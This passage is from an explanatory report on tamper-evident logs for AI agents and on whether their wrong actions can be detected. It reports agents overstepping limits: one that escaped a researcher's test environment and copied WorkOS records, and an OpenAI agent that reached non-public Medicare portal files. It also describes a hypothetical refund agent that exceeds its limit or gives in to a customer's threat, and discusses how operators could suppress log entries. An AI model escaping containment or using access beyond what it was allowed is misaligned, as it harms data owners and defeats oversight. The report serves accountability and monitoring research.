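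The auditors cannot fill this gap, because they see only hashes. McMillion's draft says they can learn how many changes there are and roughly when they happen, but not whose keys are changing. They can't tell a new user from an existing one, or a real change from a dummy that the operator added to hide how many people use the service. If an attacker adds a false key for Alice in the proper way, every auditor will sign the new map.

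Some attacks never put a false entry in the log. Somebody who takes over Alice's account can register a key that is correct for that account, so every check succeeds. McMillion also warns against mapping an internal account number to a key without logging which username the number belongs to. When Bob searches for a username, the server could then give him the number of an account that an attacker controls. McMillion considers this design equivalent to having no key transparency. Signal's check doesn't work for a contact whose phone number the app lacks, which is common when two people connected by username.

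In 2023, 9to5Mac wrote that key substitution "hasn't been seen in the wild yet". None of the four services reports catching a case in the descriptions of its system, but Signal's check is only months old, and Apple's covers only people who switched it on. A substitution could also have gone unreported, because a user who sees that verification is "unavailable" may not suspect an attack.

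## Public logs proposed for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by calling other software. If the bakery uses one to order flour through a mill's ordering service, the bakery is the agent's owner, and the hosting company that runs the software is its operator. If 200 sacks arrive instead of 20, the bakery, the hosting company and the mill may blame one another, and the most detailed account is often the agent's own record of its actions.

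Since 2025, companies and individual engineers have proposed tamper-evident logs that would record one or more of these:

- the agent's identity, including the domain or organisation that answers for it;
- changes in its status, such as a suspension;
- its actions;
- its commitments, such as a declaration of what it is about to do.

Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, so a draft's publication does not mean that the IETF supports it. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

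### The Agent Name Service

On 30 October 2026 an intruder copied records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. A week later WorkOS said the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. WorkOS had not traced the agent to its owner; the researcher came forward after reading the company's first notice. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* uses the case to explain the problem two rival projects want to fix, which is that an agent can enter another company's systems without anything to show who is responsible for it.

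One project, DNSid, has the owner publish a single signed record in the DNS. The other, the Agent Name Service (ANS), also keeps a transparency log. It came out of GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, which runs a registry. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how registration works. If the mill registers version 1.0.0 of an ordering agent at orders.example.com, the steps are:

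1. The mill submits the domain, the version number, at least one address for reaching the agent, and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registration authority, which is GoDaddy in this case, checks that the mill controls the domain, using the same automated test as many CAs.
3. It obtains two certificates. An ordinary one from a public CA secures connections to the domain. The other comes from a private CA and ties the mill's key to the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.orders.example.com. Industry rules do not let public CAs put names of this form in website certificates.
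4. It signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log, which checks the signature and adds an entry. The mill can revoke the registration later but cannot erase it.
5. It gives the mill the certificates and the text of several DNS records.
6. The mill publishes the records. One contains the web address of the log entry, and another a hash of the ordinary certificate.

A sample entry in GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025), which describes an early trial, lists the agent's name, the time, the status "VERIFIED" and the results of three checks: control of the domain, the organisation's identity, and whether the domain used signed DNS records. The log, which anyone can read, also records renewals, expiries, revocations and deprecated versions. Any change to the agent's code, including a return to older code, requires a new version number and a new registration.

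Before the bakery's agent sends money to the mill's agent, it can make up to three checks:

| Tier | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The ordinary certificate |
| Silver | The certificate, and its hash in the signed DNS records |
| Gold | Both of these, and the log entry |

The client chooses the tier. In Courtney and colleagues' design, a client that cannot reach the log falls back to the certificate and DNS checks and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore remove the log check, as attackers could with revocation checks in 2011. The mill can prevent this by attaching a log receipt to a file it publishes about the agent, but it does not have to.

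### What an ANS entry leaves open

Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has set up a convincing fake at a similar domain with a valid certificate. Because the impostor controls that domain, it can register its agent and pass all three checks. Registrants can add an official identifier for their organisation, which would help to tell the two agents apart, but this is optional. Without it, the payment agent needs to know the supplier's real domain in advance.

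Their other example is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. The log shows which version the supplier declared and when, but not which version is running. A monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the hashes in the log, so it would not detect new code if the description stayed the same. Apple's AI servers provide proof of the software they are running, but Courtney and colleagues leave this kind of proof to future work.

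The rule for a change of ownership could also help an attacker. If a new operator registers an agent at a domain that already has an active registration under another name, the registration authority must revoke the earlier one. This makes sense when somebody sells a domain. But the attackers who hijacked three country domains in September 2026 could also have passed the check that they controlled the domain, and the authority would then have had to revoke the genuine agent's registration. An owner who was reading the log would see both the new registration and the revocation.

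One organisation may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who compromised that organisation could forge entries with no independent check. As a remedy, GoDaddy and HOL, a group that works on public ledgers, drafted a method for regularly publishing the log's root hash on such a ledger. Like witness cosigning, this makes a split view detectable, but only by users who compare the roots they receive with the published ones. It does not stop the registration authority from logging a false registration.

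### How far ANS is in use

Scott Courtney of GoDaddy says in the announcement with HOL that ANS has been in production since November 2025. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* lets anyone search for registered agents and gives the public log's address, but not the number of agents. The public log distinguishes ANS from most other proposals for agents, though there is little evidence that clients check it before doing business.

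The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. It took on the project in November, with eleven supporting organisations that include Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026) describes the use so far as "early" and mentions two connections with other agent directories. The seven specification documents are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. CircleID reports that a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance found that the project's sample program used mock cryptography for demonstration, though this does not show that GoDaddy's own service does the same.

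GoDaddy has a commercial interest in the design. Its 2025 post lists the services it was creating around the registry, including agent hosting, registration, certificate management and a marketplace that charges commission. GoDaddy's public CA also signs the ordinary certificates of agents that do not supply their own. Its position resembles Google's in certificate logging, except that GoDaddy has no browser it could use to make logging compulsory.

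### Recording an agent's suspension

An identity record is more useful if it also shows whether the agent was allowed to operate at a given time. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log for this purpose as part of Hood's Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed way for agents to communicate. In this design, a governance platform, which sets up and supervises agents, issues a signed founding document for each one. A hash of that document becomes the agent's permanent ID, which the agent includes in every request.

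The platform logs an entry whenever it creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent. Entries after the first also give a reason and the agent's status before and after the change. If the platform suspended the bakery's agent at 10:00 and the mill accepted an order from the agent at 10:05, the entry would support the bakery's claim that the agent had no authority to place the order. The log does not record the order.

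Anyone who has the agent's ID and the log's address can ask for a receipt, but only the platform may submit entries. Hood argues that agents cannot forge their own audit trail because they do not have the platform's signing key. This helps if the agent misbehaves, but it helps less if the bakery's dispute is with the platform, because the platform has written all the evidence.

Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could invent agents, refuse to log genuine ones, backdate entries or show different versions of the log to different parties. He expects witnesses and monitors to reduce these risks but leaves the rules for both to a later version.

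Two of the draft's rules also seem to conflict. The platform must put the log's receipt into the founding document before hashing the document to get the agent's ID. But the log accepts the first entry only if that entry already contains an ID matching the hash of the entry's document. The platform cannot follow both rules unless the hash leaves out the receipt. Hood names no public log that follows the draft, which was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

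### A common format for receipts

Hood's receipts use a format from SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF framework published as RFC 9943. SCITT was developed to record signed statements about products such as software. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that the statement was added.

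Several proposals for AI agents build on this framework. Courtney and colleagues require an ANS log to operate as a SCITT service, although elsewhere they describe formal compliance as a future goal. Another draft, AgentROA, proposes sending records of agents' actions to logs of this kind. With a common format, one program could check receipts from different logs, but users would still have to decide which logs and issuers to trust.

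SCITT does not define what an agent should record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, found no SCITT working group draft that covered agents' calls to other services. The existing drafts dealt with supply chains, except for an individual proposal for auditing financial trades.

### Actions recorded on the operator's side

Companies that run agents already collect detailed traces of what the agents do, using commercial tools. Figuera's objection is that the same program produces both the behaviour and the record, so an attacker who controls the agent can alter both. Signing the record does not help if the signer is also under the attacker's control. He compares several systems by who signs:

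| System | Who signs the record of an action | Where the record goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No public log |
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | No public log |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs beside the agent | No public log |
| AgentROA | A gateway that the operator controls | Intended for SCITT logs |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy on the operator's side | Bundles of evidence for particular recipients |

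Figuera is promoting his own alternative, but his objection does not depend on it. A signature from the operator's gateway still protects against a misbehaving agent, as long as the agent cannot access the signing key, but it does not protect the bakery from a dishonest hosting company.

In PunkGo, a design by Jing Zhang that Figuera also discusses, the agent runs on its owner's computer instead of a hosting company's. Software at the operating-system level can observe every action and record it in a local Merkle tree. This suits people who run agents at home, but not the bakery, whose agent runs on someone else's machines.

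Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes a way for operators to keep their records private while giving outsiders some assurance. Mih considers public logs unsuitable for agents that handle private data, and thinks that registering thousands of records a day with a central service would be too slow and expensive. For the bakery's order, the procedure is:

1. The hosting company signs a record of the order and immediately adds the record's hash to its own log.
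2. At regular intervals it signs a checkpoint. This contains the log's size, a commitment to all its entries, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint.
3. It sends the checkpoint and a consistency proof to a witness. If the checkpoint does not extend the last one the witness accepted, the witness must refuse it and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering.
4. In a dispute, the hosting company presents the record with a proof that its hash is in a log the witness has confirmed.

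The log is a Merkle Mountain Range, a variant of the Merkle tree that stores entries as a row of complete trees. Seven entries form trees of four, two and one. Adding an eighth entry merges them into a single tree without changing any existing hash.

Once the witness has confirmed a checkpoint, the hosting company cannot delete or reorder the entries the checkpoint covers, or insert a record written later. With hourly checkpoints, though, the company can still change recent entries for up to an hour, plus the time the witness takes. Publishing checkpoints is optional, but a company that does so has to declare the longest interval between them, so that a witness notices if one is missing.

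Only the checkpoints leave the company, so this is not a transparency log in the usual sense. The witness has no entries to search, and nobody else can monitor the entries unless the company shows them. Mih also acknowledges that the log does not show that its records are true, that the company recorded everything, or that it has no second log. The company could leave out the order for 200 sacks and still present a valid log that looks complete. The draft dates from August 2026.

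### One Sello receipt, from order to owner

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the mill signs the record instead. Unlike the agent's operator, the mill sees the order arrive and has no reason to hide the agent's mistakes.

The bakery's agent carries an authorisation token, a signed file that tells services what it may do. In Sello the token also contains the bakery's public encryption key and can list the logs to use. The agent cannot swap in another key without invalidating the token's signature. An order then takes this path:

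1. The agent sends the order and its token to the mill.
2. The mill verifies the token, and accepts or refuses the order.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and of its reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the bakery's key and signs the encrypted version with its own.
5. It submits the result to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
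6. The bakery computes a hash of the token and asks the log for every entry labelled with that hash.
7. For each entry, the bakery verifies the inclusion proof, finds the mill's public key in a registry of services, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The finished receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. The encrypted part takes up 282 bytes, the readable header 112, and the rest is mainly the signature. In Figuera's tests, the mill's work took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and the bakery's 0.281, so the cryptography takes little time. These timings exclude network delays and any wait for a real log, because he ran the tests on a laptop with a simulated log inside the same program.

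Storage could cost more. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would produce about 40 gigabytes of receipts a day, nearly as much as all the certificate logs that mattered to browsers grew each day in 2018.

Anyone can read the header, which identifies the service that signed the receipt and the token the agent used. Even without knowing whose token it is, an outsider can see that the same one was used at a mill, a bank and a clinic. Only the bakery can read the rest of the receipt, which becomes unreadable if the bakery loses its private key.

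The receipt's standard fields contain only a hash of the order, so even the bakery cannot tell from them how many sacks its agent ordered. If the agent's record shows 20 sacks, the bakery can hash that record and see whether it matches. If it does not, the bakery has to ask the mill for the original. But the mill wrote the receipt, so it could have recorded a false order from the start to sell more flour. Sello protects the bakery from its agent and its hosting company, but it relies on receipts from other services involved in the same transaction to check the mill's honesty. Signet, another system in Figuera's comparison, has both sides sign but does not use a public log.

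If someone steals the mill's signing key, the registry records when the key stopped being valid, and owners reject any receipt the log added after that time. The thief can put a false date in a receipt but cannot change the date the log assigned to it. Figuera believes no existing transparency log is used this way. Chrome does something very similar when it sets a cut-off date for a CA and relies on the dates in SCTs.

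### When a search returns only some receipts

If the log has 20 receipts for the bakery's token and returns only ten, each of the ten passes every check, and nothing reveals that the others exist.

Figuera describes three ways this could happen. The log operator could leave entries out, by accident or on purpose. The search index might not cover the field the bakery searches. Or the bakery might search a different log from the one the mill used. The index problem already affects Sello, whose first version uses Rekor, Sigstore's log. Rekor's search does not cover arbitrary header fields such as the token hash, and Rekor's second version has no search.

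He suggests three remedies:

- **A signed answer:** The log signs a statement that its answer contains every match up to a given size. The bakery could then prove misconduct if it later found a missing receipt, though it would have to find one.
- **A full download:** The bakery copies the whole log and searches it, as certificate monitors do, so the log operator cannot filter the answers.
- **Several logs:** The mill submits each receipt to several logs and the bakery searches them all. To hide a receipt, every one of the logs would have to leave it out.

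Sello's first version requires none of these. Valsorda and others are developing an index that would address the same problem by proving that its results are complete.

### Commitments made in advance

Hood's log records only events that have already happened, so it cannot show what an agent meant to do beforehand. For declarations made in advance, he refers to the Intent Declaration Protocol, a draft by T. Sato. Under it, an agent's declared intention goes into a tamper-evident log before any software decides whether to allow the action. If the bakery's agent had declared an order of 20 sacks, nobody could later claim that it had always intended to buy 200. Hood does not say whether outsiders could read his log.

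Two other systems also fix an agent's description or policy in advance. An ANS entry can contain a hash of the agent's declared capabilities, so anyone can later check whether the agent's published description has changed. According to Figuera, Attested Intelligence has applied for a patent on running an agent under a "sealed policy" and detecting departures from it, but the resulting evidence goes to particular recipients rather than to a public log.

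None of these designs gives an agent's owner a way to log a lasting promise that others could look up, such as never placing an order above $500 without a person's approval. A single intended action or a list of capabilities is narrower than such a promise.

### Who has to log

Chrome made certificate logging work by rejecting unlogged certificates. No organisation is in a position to do the same for agents:

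| Proposal | Who signs an entry | Who can read it | Who has to log | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | The registration authority | Anyone | Only registration authorities, for agents whose owners choose to register | In use, with draft specifications |
| AGTP log | The platform that issued the agent | Anyone | Platforms that choose this way of proving identity | Draft |
| SCITT | Whoever makes the statement | Depends on the service | Nobody | Published framework |
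| PunkGo | Software on the owner's computer | The owner | Nobody | Research design |
| Checkpointed local log | The agent's operator | Whoever the operator shows it to | Nobody | Draft |
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | The owner, and anyone for the header | Nobody | Prototype |

An action that nobody reports therefore leaves no entry. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation. If the bakery's agent acts without calling a participating service, for example by buying from a second mill that does not issue receipts, the bakery finds an empty log and cannot tell whether the agent was idle. A participating mill may also answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, as Figuera recommends for speed, so an order can go ahead even if its receipt never reaches the log.

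He sketches a partial remedy in which certain services send the owner a receipt every few seconds, even when the agent has not called them. A gap in the receipts would suggest that somebody was blocking them. The receipts would not reveal a call to a service outside that group.

In May 2026 Sello had no adopters. Services would bear the cost of issuing receipts, while the agents' owners would get most of the benefit. Figuera sees three possible incentives: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, and customers who pay more for services that issue them. He does not claim that any of these exists yet.

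The EU's AI Act requires less than some of the drafts imply. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It does not mention cryptography or publication, although Hood writes that it requires these systems to record events with "cryptographically verifiable provenance". Figuera describes the article more accurately and adds that Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep the records for six months. A company can meet both requirements with private log files.

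Courtney and colleagues cite Article 50 as a sign that verifiable agent identity will become compulsory. That article requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which they can do without a registry. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

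## Whether a wrong agent action can be recognised in a log

Even if services logged everything agents did, somebody would still have to read an entry and recognise that the agent had done wrong. A domain's owner can recognise a forged certificate in a log, but it is often unclear who could judge the entry for an agent's action or what they would compare it with.

### Why a forged certificate is recognisable

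A certificate contains one narrow claim. When Google found Symantec's google.com precertificate, it knew that it had not ordered one, so it did not have to judge whether the certificate was sensible or harmful.

Transparency.dev advises people who design new logs to be clear about what the entries claim and to think about who can verify it. It warns that anyone who depends on a claim that nobody verifies could be tricked and never find out. This advice can be turned into a test with four questions, which certificates largely pass:

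1. **What claim does the entry contain?** The named key belongs to the named domain.
2. **Who knows whether the claim is true?** The domain's owner.
3. **Can that party find the entry?** Yes, by searching for the domain's name, although monitors miss some certificates.
4. **Can that party prove the fault to others?** Mostly. The CA's signature proves that the CA issued the certificate. The owner cannot prove that it ordered nothing, but browser makers expect the CA to produce records of its checks, and CrossCert's were incomplete.

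A wrong entry is even easier to recognise in a log of messaging keys, because a phone stores its own keys and can check them against the log without its owner's help. Problems are harder to recognise in a log of software signatures. The entries for TanStack's malicious packages were accurate, although the packages were malware.

Agents' actions resemble the TanStack case. A forged certificate makes a false claim, but a log entry can accurately record an agent's wrong action, so the reader needs something outside the entry to compare it with.

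### Two refunds and five kinds of entry

Suppose the bakery also uses an agent to answer complaints. The bakery lets it refund up to €100, and a payment company sends the money. The agent refunds €400 for a wedding cake. A week later it refunds €80 to a customer who threatened to post a bad review, although the cake had arrived on time and in good condition. The bakery would have refused both refunds.

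Five kinds of log entry could help the bakery to show that something went wrong:

| Kind of entry | Claim | Who knows whether it is true | What it adds about the €400 refund | What it adds about the €80 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity registration | The bakery answers for this agent | The bakery | Whose agent paid | Whose agent paid |
| Grant of authority | The agent may refund up to €100 | The bakery | The limit that the agent exceeded | Permission to pay |
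| Advance commitment | The agent will never refund more than €100 | Whoever sees a larger refund | A broken promise | Nothing |
| Single action | The agent refunded this sum at this time | The payment company and the customer | The sum | The sum |
| Model or policy version | The agent ran this model with these instructions | The operator | A possible cause | A possible cause |

**Identity registrations** are the most like certificates. The registry files them under the bakery's domain, and the bakery knows which agents it has registered, so it could spot an impostor that offered refunds to collect customers' bank details. But both refunds came from the bakery's real agent, whose registration is correct, so checking it would not expose a problem.

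**Grants of authority** also have an owner who knows whether they are genuine. The bakery would recognise a false grant with a limit of €1,000 if the log let it search for grants made in its name. If a thief had signed the grant with the bakery's own key, proving it false would be harder than proving a certificate false.

An agent's authority can also change. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out that ordinary logs record a payment without linking it to an approval. Their Internet-Draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which was due to expire on 19 November, proposes separate records for handing over authority and for every later change to it, such as an extra approval, a narrower limit or a revocation. If a manager approved a larger refund at 14:00 and the agent paid €400 at 14:05, the order of the records would show that the payment was authorised.

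The limit may be ambiguous. If the agent pays the €400 as four refunds of €100, the bakery will say the agent broke the limit and the hosting company will say it did not. The grant has to specify whether the €100 limit applies per payment, per order, per customer or per day.

Figuera's Sello produces records of single actions. Here the payment company would sign the receipt, which would give the result as "success", "error" or "denied". "Success" means that the payment company carried out the request, and no field shows whether the agent should have made it. The amount would appear only if the payment company added a field for it.

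If a signed receipt is for €400 and a signed grant limits the agent to €100 per order, the bakery can prove that the agent exceeded its limit, provided both entries clearly refer to the same agent and the same order. Anyone can check this by comparing the two numbers, without expertise in baking. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose linking records with an identifier that is passed along with each request from one system to the next.

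No such comparison shows that the €80 refund was wrong, because the registration is genuine, the sum is within the limit, and the receipt is accurate. The reason it was wrong is in the conversation with the customer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz leave this judgement to an auditor, who reads records of the instructions, prompts and approvals and decides whether the agent did what its user intended.

An auditor could find the customer's threat in the conversation and see that the bakery's instructions allowed refunds only for spoiled or late orders. But the conversation is private, so a public log could hold at most a hash of it, and the auditor would need to get the original from the bakery or the hosting company. If the instructions said only to keep customers happy, the auditor would have to guess whether the refund was wrong, since another bakery might willingly pay €80 to avoid a bad review.

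Model and policy versions are the hardest for outsiders to check, because usually only the operator knows what is running. They are still useful as evidence of what the parties had agreed. If the hosting company had logged a hash of the refund policy in advance, neither side could replace the policy after the dispute began. If the model had changed the day before the €400 refund, investigators would have a lead, but not proof that the new model caused the refund.

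### Commitments and their breaches

An advance commitment concerns the future, so nobody can say whether it is true when it enters the log. Someone can check it later only if breaking it produces an event that somebody can observe. The bakery might log any of these promises:

| Promise | What a breach looks like | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds more than €100 per order | Payments for one order that exceed €100 | The payment company, the customer and the bakery |
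| The agent pays every accepted refund within 14 days | The 15th day arrives without a payment | The customer |
| The agent asks a person before refunding more than €100 | A larger payment with no earlier approval on record | Anyone who can read both sets of records |
| The agent treats customers fairly | No particular event | Nobody, from the entries alone |

The promise of fairness, like the claim that Vim is better than Emacs, cannot be falsified. The bakery could make it more precise by promising equal refunds for equal complaints. To find a breach, people would then have to compare many refunds and agree on which complaints were equal.

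Checking whether an agent asked a person first, as promised, requires a record of approvals. If managers sometimes approve refunds by telephone, a missing record is weak evidence that the agent did not ask.

The person who sees the breach also needs a reason to report it. A customer who is still waiting for money on the 15th day will complain, but one who receives €400 instead of €100 probably won't. Customers will help enforce the deadline, but the bakery has to enforce the limit itself. It could do that from its bank statements, so the log would matter mainly in a dispute with the hosting company.

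### Promises that contradict each other

A log can also expose a fault that none of the people involved could see alone. Suppose a bakery makes one wedding cake each Saturday, and its agent promises the same Saturday to two couples. Each couple has a signed promise that looks good, and neither knows about the other, but a log containing both promises would show the conflict.

Suppose a bakery's agent promises two couples exclusive use of the same date. If the couples accept only promises that come with an inclusion proof, both promises have to be in the log. Anyone who reads the log can then find two entries for one date, just as they could find a Go module version with two hashes. They don't need to know what the bakery intended, because the agent could not honestly have made both promises. The couples can also prove the fault, because the agent signed both.

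This works only if both entries identify the date in the same form, so that a program can match them. Both couples also have to insist on logged promises, because a couple who accepts a private one gets no protection. The log needs witnesses too, because a split view would hide the conflict.

The bakery may not want competitors to read its order book. It could use a map like those used for messaging keys, in which each Saturday has exactly one hidden position. Each couple could then check that its own promise was the one at that position without seeing any other couple's promise.

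Vague promises are harder to compare. If the agent tells one flour supplier that it is the bakery's preferred partner and tells another to expect most of the orders, a program that matches fields could not determine whether the statements conflict, and the suppliers might disagree even after reading both.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament:

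| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review that covered billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
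| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |

The Australian government made the case public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records and said its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable.

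Nobody disputed that the access was wrong, so a criterion existed, but the people who could have applied it did not have the right records at hand.

A receipt signed by the portal would probably have recorded the result as "success", because the portal released the files. The agent had earlier failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A receipt from that agency might have recorded "denied" or "error". Someone who saw both receipts would have had a reason to look more closely, but neither agency would normally see the other's receipt.

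Services Australia knew which files were private but not that an agent had opened them. OpenAI had records of the agent's steps but did not identify the breach until weeks later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. Transparency.dev compares unread logs to a shop's security cameras. If nobody watches the footage until a stock count reveals a theft, it can only help explain what happened.

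A public log that listed agents' actions by website would have let Services Australia search for its own address, as a domain owner searches for certificates. The results would have included every agent that fetched ordinary public statistics, so the agency would also have needed a way to pick out requests for private files. Criminals could also use such a log to find sites that agents had managed to enter, perhaps before the owners had repaired them.

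Services Australia's own tests could confirm the flaw, but could not by themselves show who had used it or what they had read. The public has only OpenAI's word that the agent saw no patient records. If OpenAI had logged hashes of the agent's records in June, an investigator could at least have confirmed that nobody had edited them since. A further entry in August would have dated the company's discovery. Instead, documents released on 23 November, after a senator asked for them, showed that four weeks had passed between the internal record and the email.

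According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they report such incidents at their own discretion. Albanese announced that a law his government plans to introduce in 2027 would make reporting mandatory. The official recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover agents' cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour".

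A break-in has a date and a victim, so a regulator could later establish that a company had failed to report it. Misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the system's users did not intend, would include the bakery's €80 refund. A company could avoid reporting many such cases by interpreting its users' intentions broadly.

### Could rules or automated reviewers decide?

Certificates provide the best argument for clear rules. Many were improper only because the industry had written a rule against them. A SHA-1 certificate dated January 2016 contained nothing false, but it missed a deadline that CAs and browser makers had agreed on, so outsiders could recognise the violation without asking the domain's owner. Companies that use agents could write similar rules. The bakery could allow a refund only if the courier's record shows a late delivery or the customer sends a photograph of the damage.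 A program could then detect that the €80 refund lacked the required document.

Automated reviewers, AI models that read agents' records and flag suspicious ones, could handle cases that the rules do not cover. They could read private conversations and publish only their verdicts, which would avoid exposing customers. The Medicare case supports large-scale review, because OpenAI's search found a breach that the government's own systems had missed. By October, Information Age reports, OpenAI's models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Human staff could not read that much data. The company had notified over 100 organisations.

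Clear rules work, but they reduce the need for a log. If the payment company knows the €100 limit, it can refuse the €400 refund, and the log only helps to settle arguments about what the limit was. The remaining wrong actions are mostly ones that the rules do not cover or that are based on false evidence, such as a customer's photograph of somebody else's ruined cake. Even a simple rule can be hard to apply. An agent told to leave non-public files alone has to know which files are non-public, and the Medicare portal supplied some non-public files on request.

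A reviewer's verdict is also a claim that needs the same test. If a reviewer marks the €80 refund as improper, it is still the bakery that knows whether it would have approved the payment. A log could prove which reviewer gave the verdict, when, and on which record, but not that the verdict was right. The reviewer also reads the customer's message, so wording that manipulated the agent might manipulate the reviewer too.

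Review has also been slow. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and links this to the company's warning to the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, says the agents entered that government's website in June and OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, so the 48 hours began about three months after the breach.

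OpenAI was also reviewing its own agents and choosing what to disclose. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, according to KBC. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether no such breach happened or the search missed it.

Companies could measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting known cases. The bakery could add some improper refunds to its records and count how many the reviewer flagged, much as Li and colleagues tested certificate monitors by ordering certificates for their own domains. This would give an error rate only for the kinds of fault the testers planted. The rate would be most informative for break-ins and broken limits, because testers can agree in advance on what counts as one. For judgement calls like the €80 refund, the test would measure how often the reviewer agreed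 with the bakery.
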